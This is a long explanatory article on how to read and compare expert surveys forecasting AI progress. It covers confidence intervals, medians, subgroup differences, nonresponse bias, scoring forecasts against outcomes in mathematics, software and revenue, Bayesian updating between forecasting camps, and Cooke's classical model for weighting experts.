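The narrow band around ESPAI's averaged curve is a 95% confidence interval. It shows how much the average varied from sample to sample, but is easy to mistake for the range of expert opinion. The organisers produced it by bootstrapping, which means they repeatedly drew a random sample from the respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculated the average each time.

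The width of a confidence interval depends on the number of respondents as well as on how much they differ. For a simple average, a 95% interval extends about two standard deviations, divided by the square root of the number of respondents, on either side of the average. Suppose half of a group gives HLMI by 2050 a 10% chance and the other half gives it 90%, so the average is 50% and the standard deviation is 40 percentage points. With 100 respondents, the interval runs from about 42% to 58%. With 1,714, the number who answered about HLMI in 2023, it runs from about 48% to 52%. The larger survey measures the average more precisely, but its respondents are just as divided, and none of their answers lies inside the interval.

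The same arithmetic applies to ESPAI's narrower band in 2023, when almost four times as many people took the survey as in 2022. If the same share of them answered about HLMI and their opinions were as spread out as before, the larger sample alone would have cut the band's width by about half.

In his own chart, Adamczewski replaced the band with one covering the middle half of respondents' curves. He was confident that the survey's organisers understood what their interval measured, but thought casual readers might not. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

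### Medians from different people

Because the medians for different questions can come from different people, together they can describe an outlook that makes no sense. Suppose three people divide their probability among LEAP's scenarios for AI progress by 2030:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 80% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Omar | 10% | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| Petra | 10% | 10% | 80% | 100% |
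| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Mean | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |

Each person's answers add up to 100%, but the medians add up to 30%, as if there were a 70% chance that none of the three scenarios would happen. The means still add up to 100%, which is why Murphy and colleagues reported means for questions of this kind and medians for most others. But the means also describe this group poorly, because they make it look as if people have no idea which scenario to expect, when each of them is 80% sure of one.

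The mismatch is much smaller in real data. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave median probabilities of 38.3%, 50% and 10%, which add up to 98.3%. Even a small mismatch can still affect published figures. To chart the future labor force, the researchers added the median forecasts for the unemployed and for blue-collar, white-collar and service workers, then subtracted the total from 100% to get the share of everyone else. That share isn't a median of anyone's forecasts, and it includes any mismatch among the other four medians.

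Medians for unrelated questions need the same care, even when the answers don't have to add up to a total. LEAP's median expert forecasts were that AI would assist 18% of US work hours in 2030 and use 7% of US electricity. An analyst who divided one figure by the other to estimate the electricity needed per hour of assistance might get a ratio that no panellist believes. The medians don't show whether the experts who expected the most use of AI also expected far higher electricity consumption or expected AI to become more energy-efficient.

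Different people answered ESPAI's HLMI and FAOL questions, so a sentence such as "AI researchers expect machines to do every task by 2047 but not every occupation until 2116" combines two groups' answers into a single opinion that no respondent was asked to consider.

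## Comparing groups of respondents

A survey's median depends on its mix of respondents, so it can move without anyone changing their mind. In a hypothetical survey of 70 academics and 30 people from industry, 30% of the academics and 70% of the industry staff give at least a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040. That is 21 people from each group, or 42% of the sample, so the median year for a 50% chance is later than 2040. If the organisers weight the two groups equally, the share rises to 50% and the median moves to 2040.

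The right weighting depends on whom the median should describe. If every answer counts once, the median describes the people who replied. If each group is weighted by its true size, the median describes the whole field, provided someone can say who belongs to it. Equal weights suit a reader who sees the groups as separate sources of knowledge and doesn't want larger groups to have more influence. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gives equal weight to computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy staff, although Murphy and colleagues note that 36% of the people they invited came from industry.

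### The four groups behind 2040

The mix of respondents can greatly affect a survey's median. For example, Müller and Bostrom's headline year of 2040 combines answers from 170 respondents in four groups, which replied at very different rates.

| Group | Replies | Median 50% year |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
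| Members of the Greek association for AI | 26 of 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2050 |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 |

The overall median is the same as that of the AGI conference group, and eight to ten years earlier than the medians of the other three groups. People from the AGI conferences made up 20% of those invited but 42% of those who replied. They had also chosen to attend a conference about machines with general intelligence, so they probably thought such machines were more achievable than most of their colleagues did.

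A combined median can't fall outside the range of the group medians. Any other weighting of these four groups would therefore have given a year between 2040 and 2050, so the headline median could only have stayed the same or been later.

### Where researchers studied

The best-known subgroup result in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) compares respondents by where they took their first degree. In 2016, the combined forecast for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 30 years among those who had studied in Asia and 74 years among those who had studied in North America. In that round, 259 people answered the HLMI question, so each regional group was fairly small.

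The 11-year gap in 2023 is based on much larger groups. Grace and colleagues had answers from 624 people who had studied in Asia, 499 in Europe, 414 in North America and 72 elsewhere.

The 44-year gap is between Asia and North America, while the 11-year gap is between Asia and everyone else, including Europe, so the two figures don't show that the gap shrank. All the forecast dates were also earlier by 2023, which leaves less room for a gap measured in years. The direction of the difference has recurred from survey to survey, so it is better established than the size.

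Nobody has shown why forecasts differ by the region of a respondent's first degree. Region may be a proxy for age, research area, the press respondents read or how they understand the question, and it doesn't show where they live or work now. Seniority doesn't seem to be the explanation. In 2023, neither time in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on HLMI forecasts, although those comparisons used groups of only 36 to 65 people.

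### Experts, superforecasters and the public

LEAP's first three waves allow a broader comparison between 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. Murphy and colleagues picked out 68 forecasts in which a higher answer clearly meant either more or less AI progress, and tested whether superforecasters and the public each answered differently from the experts.

| Compared with experts | Predicted less progress | No significant difference | Predicted more progress | Average Cliff's delta |
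|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 71% of forecasts | 9% | 21% | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 26% of forecasts | 69% | 4% | 0.098 |

Cliff's delta, in the last column, measures how consistently one group's answers are higher than another's. Across all possible pairs of one expert and one member of the public, it is the share in which the expert gave the higher answer minus the share in which the expert gave the lower one. It is 1 if every expert gave a higher answer than every member of the public, 0 if neither group tends to be higher, and −1 if every expert gave a lower answer.

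For instance, if three experts answer 10, 20 and 40, and three members of the public answer 5, 15 and 30, there are nine pairs of one expert and one member of the public. The expert's answer is higher in six pairs and lower in three, so Cliff's delta is (6 − 3)/9, or 0.33. It would still be 0.33 if the highest expert had answered 400, because it depends only on which answer in each pair is higher.

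Comparing experts with the public, Murphy and colleagues write that a random expert is "16% more likely" to predict faster progress than chance would suggest. This is easy to misread, because if there are no ties, a delta of 0.16 means that the expert expects more progress in 58% of pairs and the member of the public does in 42%. For superforecasters, the split is about 55% to 45%. Experts as a group therefore expect more progress, but someone trying to tell which of two people is the expert from their forecasts alone would often be wrong.

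The table also makes the public look more unusual than it is. Experts differed significantly from the public on nine in ten forecasts and from superforecasters on only three in ten. The average deltas are much closer than these rates suggest, because the rates also depend on sample size. With 1,400 people in one group, a test can detect a delta of about 0.07, but with 60 the smallest delta it can detect is about 0.16. A result of "no significant difference" can therefore mean either that two groups agree or that one of them is too small for the test to detect a difference.

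On some questions the groups were far apart. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, compared with 12% for the public and 8% for superforecasters. But superforecasters gave the highest forecast for AI-discovered drugs, expecting them to bring in 45% of the sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, compared with 25% for experts and 15% for the public. The public's forecast for these drugs was higher than the experts' for 2027 but lower for 2040.

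Carelessness probably doesn't explain why members of the public gave lower forecasts than the experts. Murphy and colleagues took 832 people who had made forecasts in an earlier project and split them into a more accurate and a less accurate group. The groups didn't differ significantly on half of the 68 forecasts. On the rest, the more accurate group expected less progress slightly more often than it expected more.

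### Why job categories explain so little

LEAP found little sign that economists are more doubtful about AI progress than other experts, or that people at AI companies are more optimistic, despite their reputations. Its four expert categories form six pairs, which gives 408 comparisons across the 68 forecasts. Only 32 of these (7.8%) were statistically significant.

At a 5% threshold, about 20 of the 408 comparisons would be significant by chance if the categories held identical views. Murphy and colleagues found 32, which they call similar to what chance would produce. That is noticeably more than 20, but the excess is weak evidence of a real difference because the comparisons aren't independent. The same people answered many of the questions, often for several years and at several levels of probability, so one unusual group of economists could produce a cluster of significant results.

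Searching a survey for interesting subgroups is likely to turn up false positives. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. A single result, such as women in one field expecting AGI sooner than men in another, is therefore weak evidence until it is replicated in a new sample. ESPAI's regional gap is convincing mainly because it has been replicated in this way.

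Small groups create the opposite problem, because tests can miss real differences. LEAP had 76 computer scientists, 76 industry staff, 68 economists and 119 policy staff. For a difference between economists and computer scientists to be significant, Cliff's delta has to reach about 0.19. If the true delta were 0.16, the same as between experts and the public, a test would detect the difference only about four times in ten. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons have less statistical power.

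LEAP has shown that any differences between the categories are small compared with the differences among individuals, but not that the categories agree. The separately recruited samples in Karger and colleagues' study follow the same pattern. On average, its economists gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14% chance, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. Among AI industry and policy staff alone, the middle half of answers about slow progress ranged from 16.5% to 60%.

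A reader can infer very little about someone's forecast from knowing that they are an economist, so adding economists to LEAP or removing some would probably not change its medians much.

### Grouping people by their reasons

In 2025, LEAP asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Only one had been solved at the time. All the expert categories, the superforecasters and the public gave broadly similar forecasts. But a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 30% or less, and another quarter at about 81% or more, so something other than job category may separate the optimists from the sceptics.

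The respondents' written explanations separate high forecasts from low ones more clearly than their job titles do. Most respondents with high forecasts thought that gradual improvements to current language models would be enough, especially if the models worked with mathematicians and proof-checking software. Those with low forecasts often said that the current approach couldn't produce the new ideas these problems demand, and that AI would need a different design. The two sides also interpreted "substantially assist" differently. Some would count any meaningful speedup of human work, while others noticed that the question required a contribution that people probably couldn't have made without AI.

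The first of these disagreements is about AI, and new evidence could settle it. The organisers could remove the second by rewriting the definition, because it is about what the question means. Comparing computer scientists with economists would not have revealed either disagreement.

Choosing the groups after seeing the answers can create the appearance of a division that isn't there. Suppose a thousand people's 50% years form a single bell curve, centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of 15 years. An analyst who splits them at 2050 and calls the halves "optimists" and "sceptics" will find medians of about 2040 and 2060. This 20-year gap is not evidence of two camps, because splitting any spread-out set of answers in half would produce a gap.

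Grouping respondents by their reasons is safer, but only slightly if the analyst already knows their forecasts. LEAP's summaries compare the explanations of people with high and low forecasts, so the groups were set before anyone looked for differences in reasoning. Someone who reads explanations already sorted by forecast may notice the arguments that fit and overlook a sceptic who also thought current models were good enough. Respondents may also choose a number first and find reasons for it afterwards.

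A stricter method would have readers label each explanation without seeing the forecast, using categories fixed in advance. The analyst could then check whether people who consider current models sufficient give higher probabilities. A still better test would use the labels from one survey wave to predict the same people's answers in a later one. If the groups only reflected how the analyst sorted the first set of answers, they would predict little in the second. LEAP is well suited to this test because it surveys the same people repeatedly and collects their reasons each time.

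### Two samples of economists

Even two samples of the same profession can give different medians. In early 2026, LEAP's panel answered a shortened version of the survey that Karger and colleagues had designed for their study of AI's economic effects. Both versions used the same three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. Economists' median probability for the rapid scenario was 10% in the original study and 20% in LEAP.

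The table gives medians, with the middle half of the answers in brackets.

| Group | Rapid, economic-effects study | Rapid, LEAP | Slow, economic-effects study | Slow, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% (7–20%) | 20% (10–30%) | 40% (17–60%) | 25% (15–40%) |
| AI industry and policy staff | 15% (5–20%) | 23% (12–30%) | 30% (17–60%) | 20% (10–30%) |
| Superforecasters | 10% (5–15%) | 15% (10–28%) | 41% (30–66%) | 26% (15–34%) |
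| Public | 19% (5–25%) | 20% (15–29%) | 30% (20–60%) | 28% (20–35%) |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two samples of economists. With 69 economists in one sample, 54 in the other, and answers this spread out, a ten-point difference between the medians is about three times its standard error. The remaining explanations are differences in recruitment, timing and the survey itself.

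The two projects recruited economists differently. Karger and colleagues sought economists who work on AI, economists who study growth and technology, and well-known economists in general, but only two of the 69 came from the last group. About 60% of their economists were in Europe. LEAP recruited highly cited authors on AI and technology, members of an American panel of leading economists, and people who attended conferences on the economics of AI. Its members also agreed to answer questions about AI every month for years, a commitment that may attract economists who expect AI to matter.

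Timing could also have contributed. The economic-effects study ran from October 2025 to the end of February 2026, while LEAP's wave ran from 9 February to 2 March. Most LEAP panellists therefore had up to four more months of AI news to consider.

But the table shows a difference between the studies in every group, not just among economists. In the economic-effects study, a quarter of each group gave the slow scenario at least a 60% chance. In LEAP, the corresponding probability was between 30% and 40% for every group, including the public. Because the difference appears in all four groups, it probably comes from something they had in common, such as the date or the survey, rather than from how one project found its economists.

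The survey could have had this effect if LEAP's panellists misread the question. Many had answered the 2025 version, which asked what share of the panel's vote each scenario would get, whereas Karger and colleagues asked for each scenario's chance of winning that vote. Expected shares are usually less extreme than chances of winning, so panellists who were still thinking of shares would have given less extreme answers, as LEAP's did. This is only a guess, but it fits the narrower ranges better than timing alone does, because news of faster progress should have raised the public's median for the rapid scenario by more than one point.

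Karger and colleagues could test the effect of timing with data they already have by comparing people who answered their survey in October with those who answered in February. If the later group's forecasts looked like LEAP's, timing would be the likely cause. LEAP could test the survey's effect by asking half of each group for shares and the other half for probabilities.

The comparison between all experts in the two surveys is harder to interpret because the mix of professions also differs. Economists made up 57% of the experts in the economic-effects study but 23% of those in LEAP's wave. The overall median for rapid progress was again 10% in one and 20% in the other, and the mix could explain part of that gap. Yet despite their different views of AI, the economists in both samples had the same median for their main economic forecast, 2.5% annual US growth in 2030.

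### Who replied, and who didn't

All these comparisons include only people who chose to answer. In 2023, ESPAI's organisers reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%, down from 17% in 2022. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%. The analysis also suggests that the expected rate is about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

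A low response rate leaves a lot of room for bias, though it doesn't prove that a survey is biased. Suppose half of the respondents think transformative AI is at least 50% likely by 2045, but only 40% of the people who ignored the invitation do. If 15% of the people invited responded, the true share among everyone invited would be 41.5%, close to the 40% among those who didn't reply.

To prevent self-selection, the organisers described the topic vaguely, as the future of AI progress, so that people couldn't easily decide whether to take part based on their opinions. They also offered everyone $50, after a trial in which only some researchers were offered the money showed that payment raised the response rate substantially. However, the emails linked to earlier rounds, and by 2023 many researchers knew the survey.

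Grace and colleagues then used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

Such imbalances distort the forecast only if the characteristic is correlated with people's answers. Most of the characteristics the organisers checked had no significant link with HLMI dates, but region did. Among respondents whose region is known, 39% had studied in Asia. If people who studied in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person, they would make up about 46% of those invited. Raising their weight from 39% to 46%, with a gap of 11 years between their forecasts and those of other respondents, would bring the 2047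 date forward by roughly one year. That is much less than the effect of changing the question's framing.

The organisers also widened the survey from two publication venues to six between 2022 and 2023, which could have caused part of the shift towards earlier dates. This seems not to have happened for HLMI, since in 2023 people from the two original venues and people from only the new ones gave dates about three months apart. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the difference was about six years, which is still small compared with the 48-year shift between the two rounds.

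None of these checks can rule out that people who responded and people who didn't hold different opinions that no public record reveals. Researchers who find forecasts of advanced AI silly may delete the survey email, whatever their region or job. Only about one respondent in ten said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than people, so enthusiasts and campaigners didn't dominate the sample. But the organisers don't know the figure for people who didn't respond.

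LEAP and the economic-effects study took more of respondents' time and had lower response rates. About 7% of the people on LEAP's expert lists completed at least one survey, and the rate was 3.5% among those listed under industry. For the economic-effects study, Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) finished the survey, which took eight hours on average.

Both projects compared the people who took part with their original lists. In LEAP, 28% of the experts who took part had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. Effective altruism is a movement that directs money and careers to where they might do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. Staff of leading AI labs made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. The economists who took part in Karger and colleagues' study were younger, more often European and less often published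 in the top journals than those on the original list.

LEAP corrects for this with a method from opinion polling called raking. The analyst adjusts each respondent's weight until one characteristic, such as age, matches the original list, then does the same for the next. Each adjustment slightly disturbs the earlier matches, so the analyst repeats the cycle until all the characteristics match closely. After raking, people with ties to effective altruism accounted for 12% of LEAP's first wave and staff of leading labs for 16%.

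Weighting hardly changed the medians. The typical change was zero in each of the three waves, and the largest was 0.38 of a standard deviation. Karger and colleagues weighted their economists by experience and continent, and most results changed little, although some long-term forecasts of how many people will be working changed more. These results suggest that imbalances in the measured characteristics had little effect on most forecasts. But weighting assumes that the lab staff who answered think like those who didn't. If the busiest or most optimistic people at AI companies never reply, giving their colleagues more weight won't recover their views. Murphy and colleagues also used unweighted answers to test for differences between groups, so effective altruists are still overrepresented in the comparison between experts and the public.

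A panel can also change after recruitment. The number of experts completing LEAP's survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, and then by only 4%. If the people who leave have different views from those who stay, the median can shift even if no one's forecast has changed. Comparing only people who answered in both waves avoids this.

When anyone can join a survey, there is no list of invited people to compare respondents with, so nobody can calculate a response rate or work out how the people who didn't take it would have answered. The AI Futures Project's 2026 survey reports a median of 2030 for human-level AI, 17 years earlier than ESPAI's date for HLMI. Definitions and timing account for some of that gap, since ESPAI's respondents answered in 2023. But the project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast, and its readers are more likely than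 most people to find such a scenario plausible. A larger turnout wouldn't help, because surveying more readers of the same kind would only measure that readership's opinion more precisely.

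## How survey medians have compared with what happened

Nobody can yet check forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, but some shorter-term forecasts by the same kinds of panel can now be compared with what happened. AI has mostly moved faster than the median respondent expected on mathematics, software and company revenue, which favours the respondents who expected fast progress. On jobs, economic growth and public opinion, respondents at the middle or slow end of the group, who expected little change, have been more accurate.

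### Two forecasts about mathematics

In 2025, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave AI a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues report that the middle half of the answers ran from 10% to 50%. In September 2026, AI solved one of the problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

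LEAP's official score may take much longer because the question resolves on reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, and formal validation could take several years (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

A single event can't prove that 20% was the wrong answer, because one in five events given a 20% chance should happen. It only shows which forecasters did better this time. A common penalty is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, where an event that happened counts as 1. The penalty is 0.81 for a forecast of 10%, 0.64 for 20% and 0.25 for 50%. The quarter of experts who said 50% or more did best, but someone who answers 50% to every question would also have been in that group.

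It is more telling that the solution came so early. Todd, a LEAP panellist more optimistic about AI than most, had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. AI Impacts asked over 1,000 researchers about such problems in December 2024, and their median date for a solution was about 2054.

LEAP's other mathematical forecast concerned FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems whose answers a computer can check. The best score was 19% when the experts answered. Their median forecast for the end of 2030 was 75%, and a quarter of them expected 60% or less. Only 23% of them expected at least 90% by then, but the best score had already reached 94% by September 2026, according to Todd.

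The comparison still holds when limited to the tiers LEAP asked about, Tiers 1 to 3, which leave out the hardest problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 295 problems in those tiers and 43 in Tier 4. Todd calls the 94% a FrontierMath score without specifying the tiers. If it covered all 338 problems, about 20 answers would be wrong. Even if all of them were in Tiers 1 to 3, the score there would be 93%.

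However, the test has changed since the forecasts. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed 5 more. If it had been impossible to score on any of those 128 flawed problems, the highest possible score on the old version would have been 57%, and the experts' forecast of 75% could never have been reached. The real maximum was probably higher, since a flawed problem can still have a correct stored answer. But some of the rise to 94% may come from these changes, so it is clearer that the experts underestimated the pace of progress than by how many percentage points.

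### Forecasts of METR's time horizon

The research organisation METR measures the length of software tasks that AI models can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need. A forecast of this time horizon at 80% success therefore can't be scored against a result at 50%.

LEAP's spring 2026 wave asked what the longest horizon at 80% success would be by the end of the year. The median was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Anthropic's Mythos preview had passed 3 hours before the survey closed. In October, Todd thought a forecast of 6 hours by the end of the year was on track. If so, all three medians were too low by nearly half, and choosing the best of the three groups would have made almost no difference.

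In the same wave, the median forecast for when the horizon would reach 8 hours was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon of 6 hours at the end of 2026 would grow to 8 hours by the middle of February 2027.

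One well-informed person, Cotra, has forecast the time horizon at 50% success. In January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra guessed that the year-end figure would pass 100 hours.

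Kinniment and colleagues' November figure for the best public models is up to 27 hours. Another six weeks at the same doubling time would bring it to about 35 hours. The January forecast was somewhat low, but its range has included the result so far. The March guess, which was meant to correct that forecast, looks much too high.

METR had added new, harder tasks, so the scale is not quite the one Cotra was forecasting. The lengths are also rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human working times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, although the doubling time hardly changed. For a horizon of 27 hours, that gives a range of about 12 to 62 hours. The range includes the January forecast but not the March one, which was evidently an overcorrection for the earlier forecast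 being too slow.

### A survey whose median was close

AI Digest recruited the 421 forecasters for its 2025 survey mostly through its own newsletter and social media. Half of the forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes, using Epoch AI's scoring.

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
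|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
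| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark medians were about right on the whole. Two were nearly exact, two were too low and one was too high. Revenue was almost double its forecast, and public concern was less than a third of its forecast.

The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but this was partly luck, because it combined answers from two groups that erred in opposite directions. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median was about 30% below the eventual score among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards.

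The AI Digest median, which came from people who already expected fast progress, was still close to the actual result. LEAP surveyed a broader panel of experts some months later, and its median was far too low. In August 2025, Todd forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts but lower than the AI Digest median for the end of 2025.

The AI Futures Project points out that since these forecasters were about right on benchmarks, their median for HLMI "would naively indicate" that the world is on course for 2030. The qualifier "naively" is needed because forecasters with different HLMI timelines predicted the benchmarks about equally well. When Epoch AI split them by timeline, those who expected HLMI after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). We therefore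 can't use benchmark accuracy to judge which group is right about HLMI.

### Superforecasters, experts and company leaders

In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts that superforecasters and domain experts made in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three about benchmarks, the superforecasters gave what actually happened an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave it 24.6%. The median forecasts of both groups underestimated the pace of progress, though the experts were closer.

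Todd's review of the 18 months to October 2026 puts the groups in the same order, with superforecasters and the public furthest behind actual progress and AI experts closer to it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests it would have been reasonable to expect anything they promised within six months to take six to eighteen months.

Even forecasts of very fast progress could be too low on revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was $100 billion by July. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Overall, though, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

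Todd also notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. The review is informal, and Todd, who was a participant, chose which forecasts to discuss. A selection of mainly economic forecasts would have led to a less dramatic headline. Still, the review's main finding agrees with the results from LEAP's own questions and from the tournament.

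### Why many misses may count as few

Ten forecasts that were all too low may amount to only one or two independent pieces of evidence against the forecasters. The same models produced the results in mathematics and in software, and much of the gain in both came from reinforcement learning, a training method that works best where a computer can check the answer. A panel that underestimated this method would have predicted progress that was too slow on every question that depended on it.

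Statisticians can put a number on the overlap. If the errors on n questions all have a correlation of ρ with one another, then for estimating a panel's general bias they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.6, that is 10/6.4, or about 1.6.

Surveying more people doesn't correct an error they all share. In the AI Digest survey, 111 people gave valid ranges for revenue that they were 80% sure contained the answer, but only 58% of the ranges did. The organisers had shown all of them the same outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents multiplied the starting figure by two or three, but revenue grew 4.8 times. The outdated figure and one year of surprising growth explain most of the misses, so the 111 ranges were far from independent tests of judgment.

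### From benchmarks to transformative AI

Even a perfect record of forecasting benchmark scores would not show how much those scores matter. METR has tested models on some research tasks where success is hard to check. It asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

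Mathematics has a similar gap. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open problems chosen for their interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). A larger budget might well change that, and AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. But a score of 94% on problems with known answers poorly predicted the result on these 68.

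Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-based estimates of AI time horizons with figures from inside AI companies. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own staff's work and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is expected because everyday research is messier than a benchmark task, but one this wide makes it risky to convert a benchmark trend into a date for transformative AI.

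People who expect transformative AI soon usually do so because they expect AI to speed up AI research. In November 2026, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to 2027. Previously, even the most bullish of them had given such an AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. METR's estimate tests whether AI is speeding up AI research, which a FrontierMath score doesn't. However, it covers only one company's research, and the rest of the economy could respond much more slowly.

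### Shifting weight between two camps

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a result should change a reader's trust in each camp:

new odds on the fast camp = old odds × (chance of the result if the fast camp is right / chance if the slow camp is right)

Suppose a reader gives 30% weight to a fast camp, which thinks transformative AI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2040, and 70% weight to a slow camp, which thinks the chance is 20%. The reader's own forecast is then 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38%.

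If the fast camp puts the chance that AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem at 50% and the slow camp puts it at 10%, they are as far apart as the ends of the middle half of LEAP's forecasts. The likelihood ratio is then 5 when AI solves one. The odds on the fast camp rise from 3:7 to 15:7, giving it a weight of 68%, and the reader's forecast for 2040 rises to 61%.

A high FrontierMath score adds almost nothing once AI has solved a Millennium Prize Problem, because both camps will then expect it to do well on easier problems. If the fast camp now gives a high score a 95% chance and the slow camp gives it 90%, the score barely changes the weight on the fast camp. Using their earlier estimates of, say, 40% and 10% would mistakenly multiply the odds by 4 and raise that weight to 90%.

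The first update was also too large if the camps differ about transformative AI for reasons unrelated to mathematics. Suppose 70% of the fast camp and 40% of the slow camp were optimists who gave the Millennium result a 50% chance, and everyone else gave it 10%. The average chance is then 38% in the fast camp and 26% in the slow camp, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.5.

| What the reader assumes | Likelihood ratio | Weight on the fast camp | Forecast for 2040 |
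|---|---|---|---|
| Before any result | – | 30% | 38% |
| Millennium result, with camps at 50% and 10% | 5 | 68% | 61% |
| FrontierMath added as an independent result | 20 | 90% | 74% |
| FrontierMath added as a related result | 5.3 | 69% | 62% |
| Millennium result only, with camps at 38% and 26% | 1.5 | 39% | 43% |

The last row is probably nearest to the real situation, because people with early and late timelines in the AI Digest survey predicted benchmark results about equally well. Results that favored the slow camp also count. If the fast camp had given a 70% chance that GDP and employment would show no large effect by now, and the slow camp 95%, the likelihood ratio would be 0.74. That would bring the weight on the fast camp in the last row back down to 32%, almost where it began.

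All the probabilities in this example are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. For a real calculation, each camp would have to write down its probabilities before the outcome is known. Otherwise both camps could say afterwards that they had expected it.

### Weighting experts by tested accuracy

An organiser can test each person and give the more accurate ones more weight, instead of sorting people into camps. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed the best-known method, which he calls the classical model.

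The experts answer the questions of interest along with about ten or more test questions from the same field, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives low, middle and high values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If these probabilities are right, 5% of the true answers should fall below the low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value.

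The organiser compares these expected shares, p, with the shares that actually occurred, s, by calculating

2N × Σ s log(s/p)

for N test questions, where the logarithm is the natural one. A standard statistical test turns this number into the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. That probability is the expert's accuracy score.

Suppose that Quinn and Rosa each answer ten test questions. Quinn's four counts are 1, 4, 4 and 1, which is about what we would expect from Quinn's ranges, and the accuracy score is 0.83. Rosa's counts are 3, 2, 1 and 4. Her ranges should have contained nine of the ten answers, but seven fell outside them, and her score is about 0.0001.

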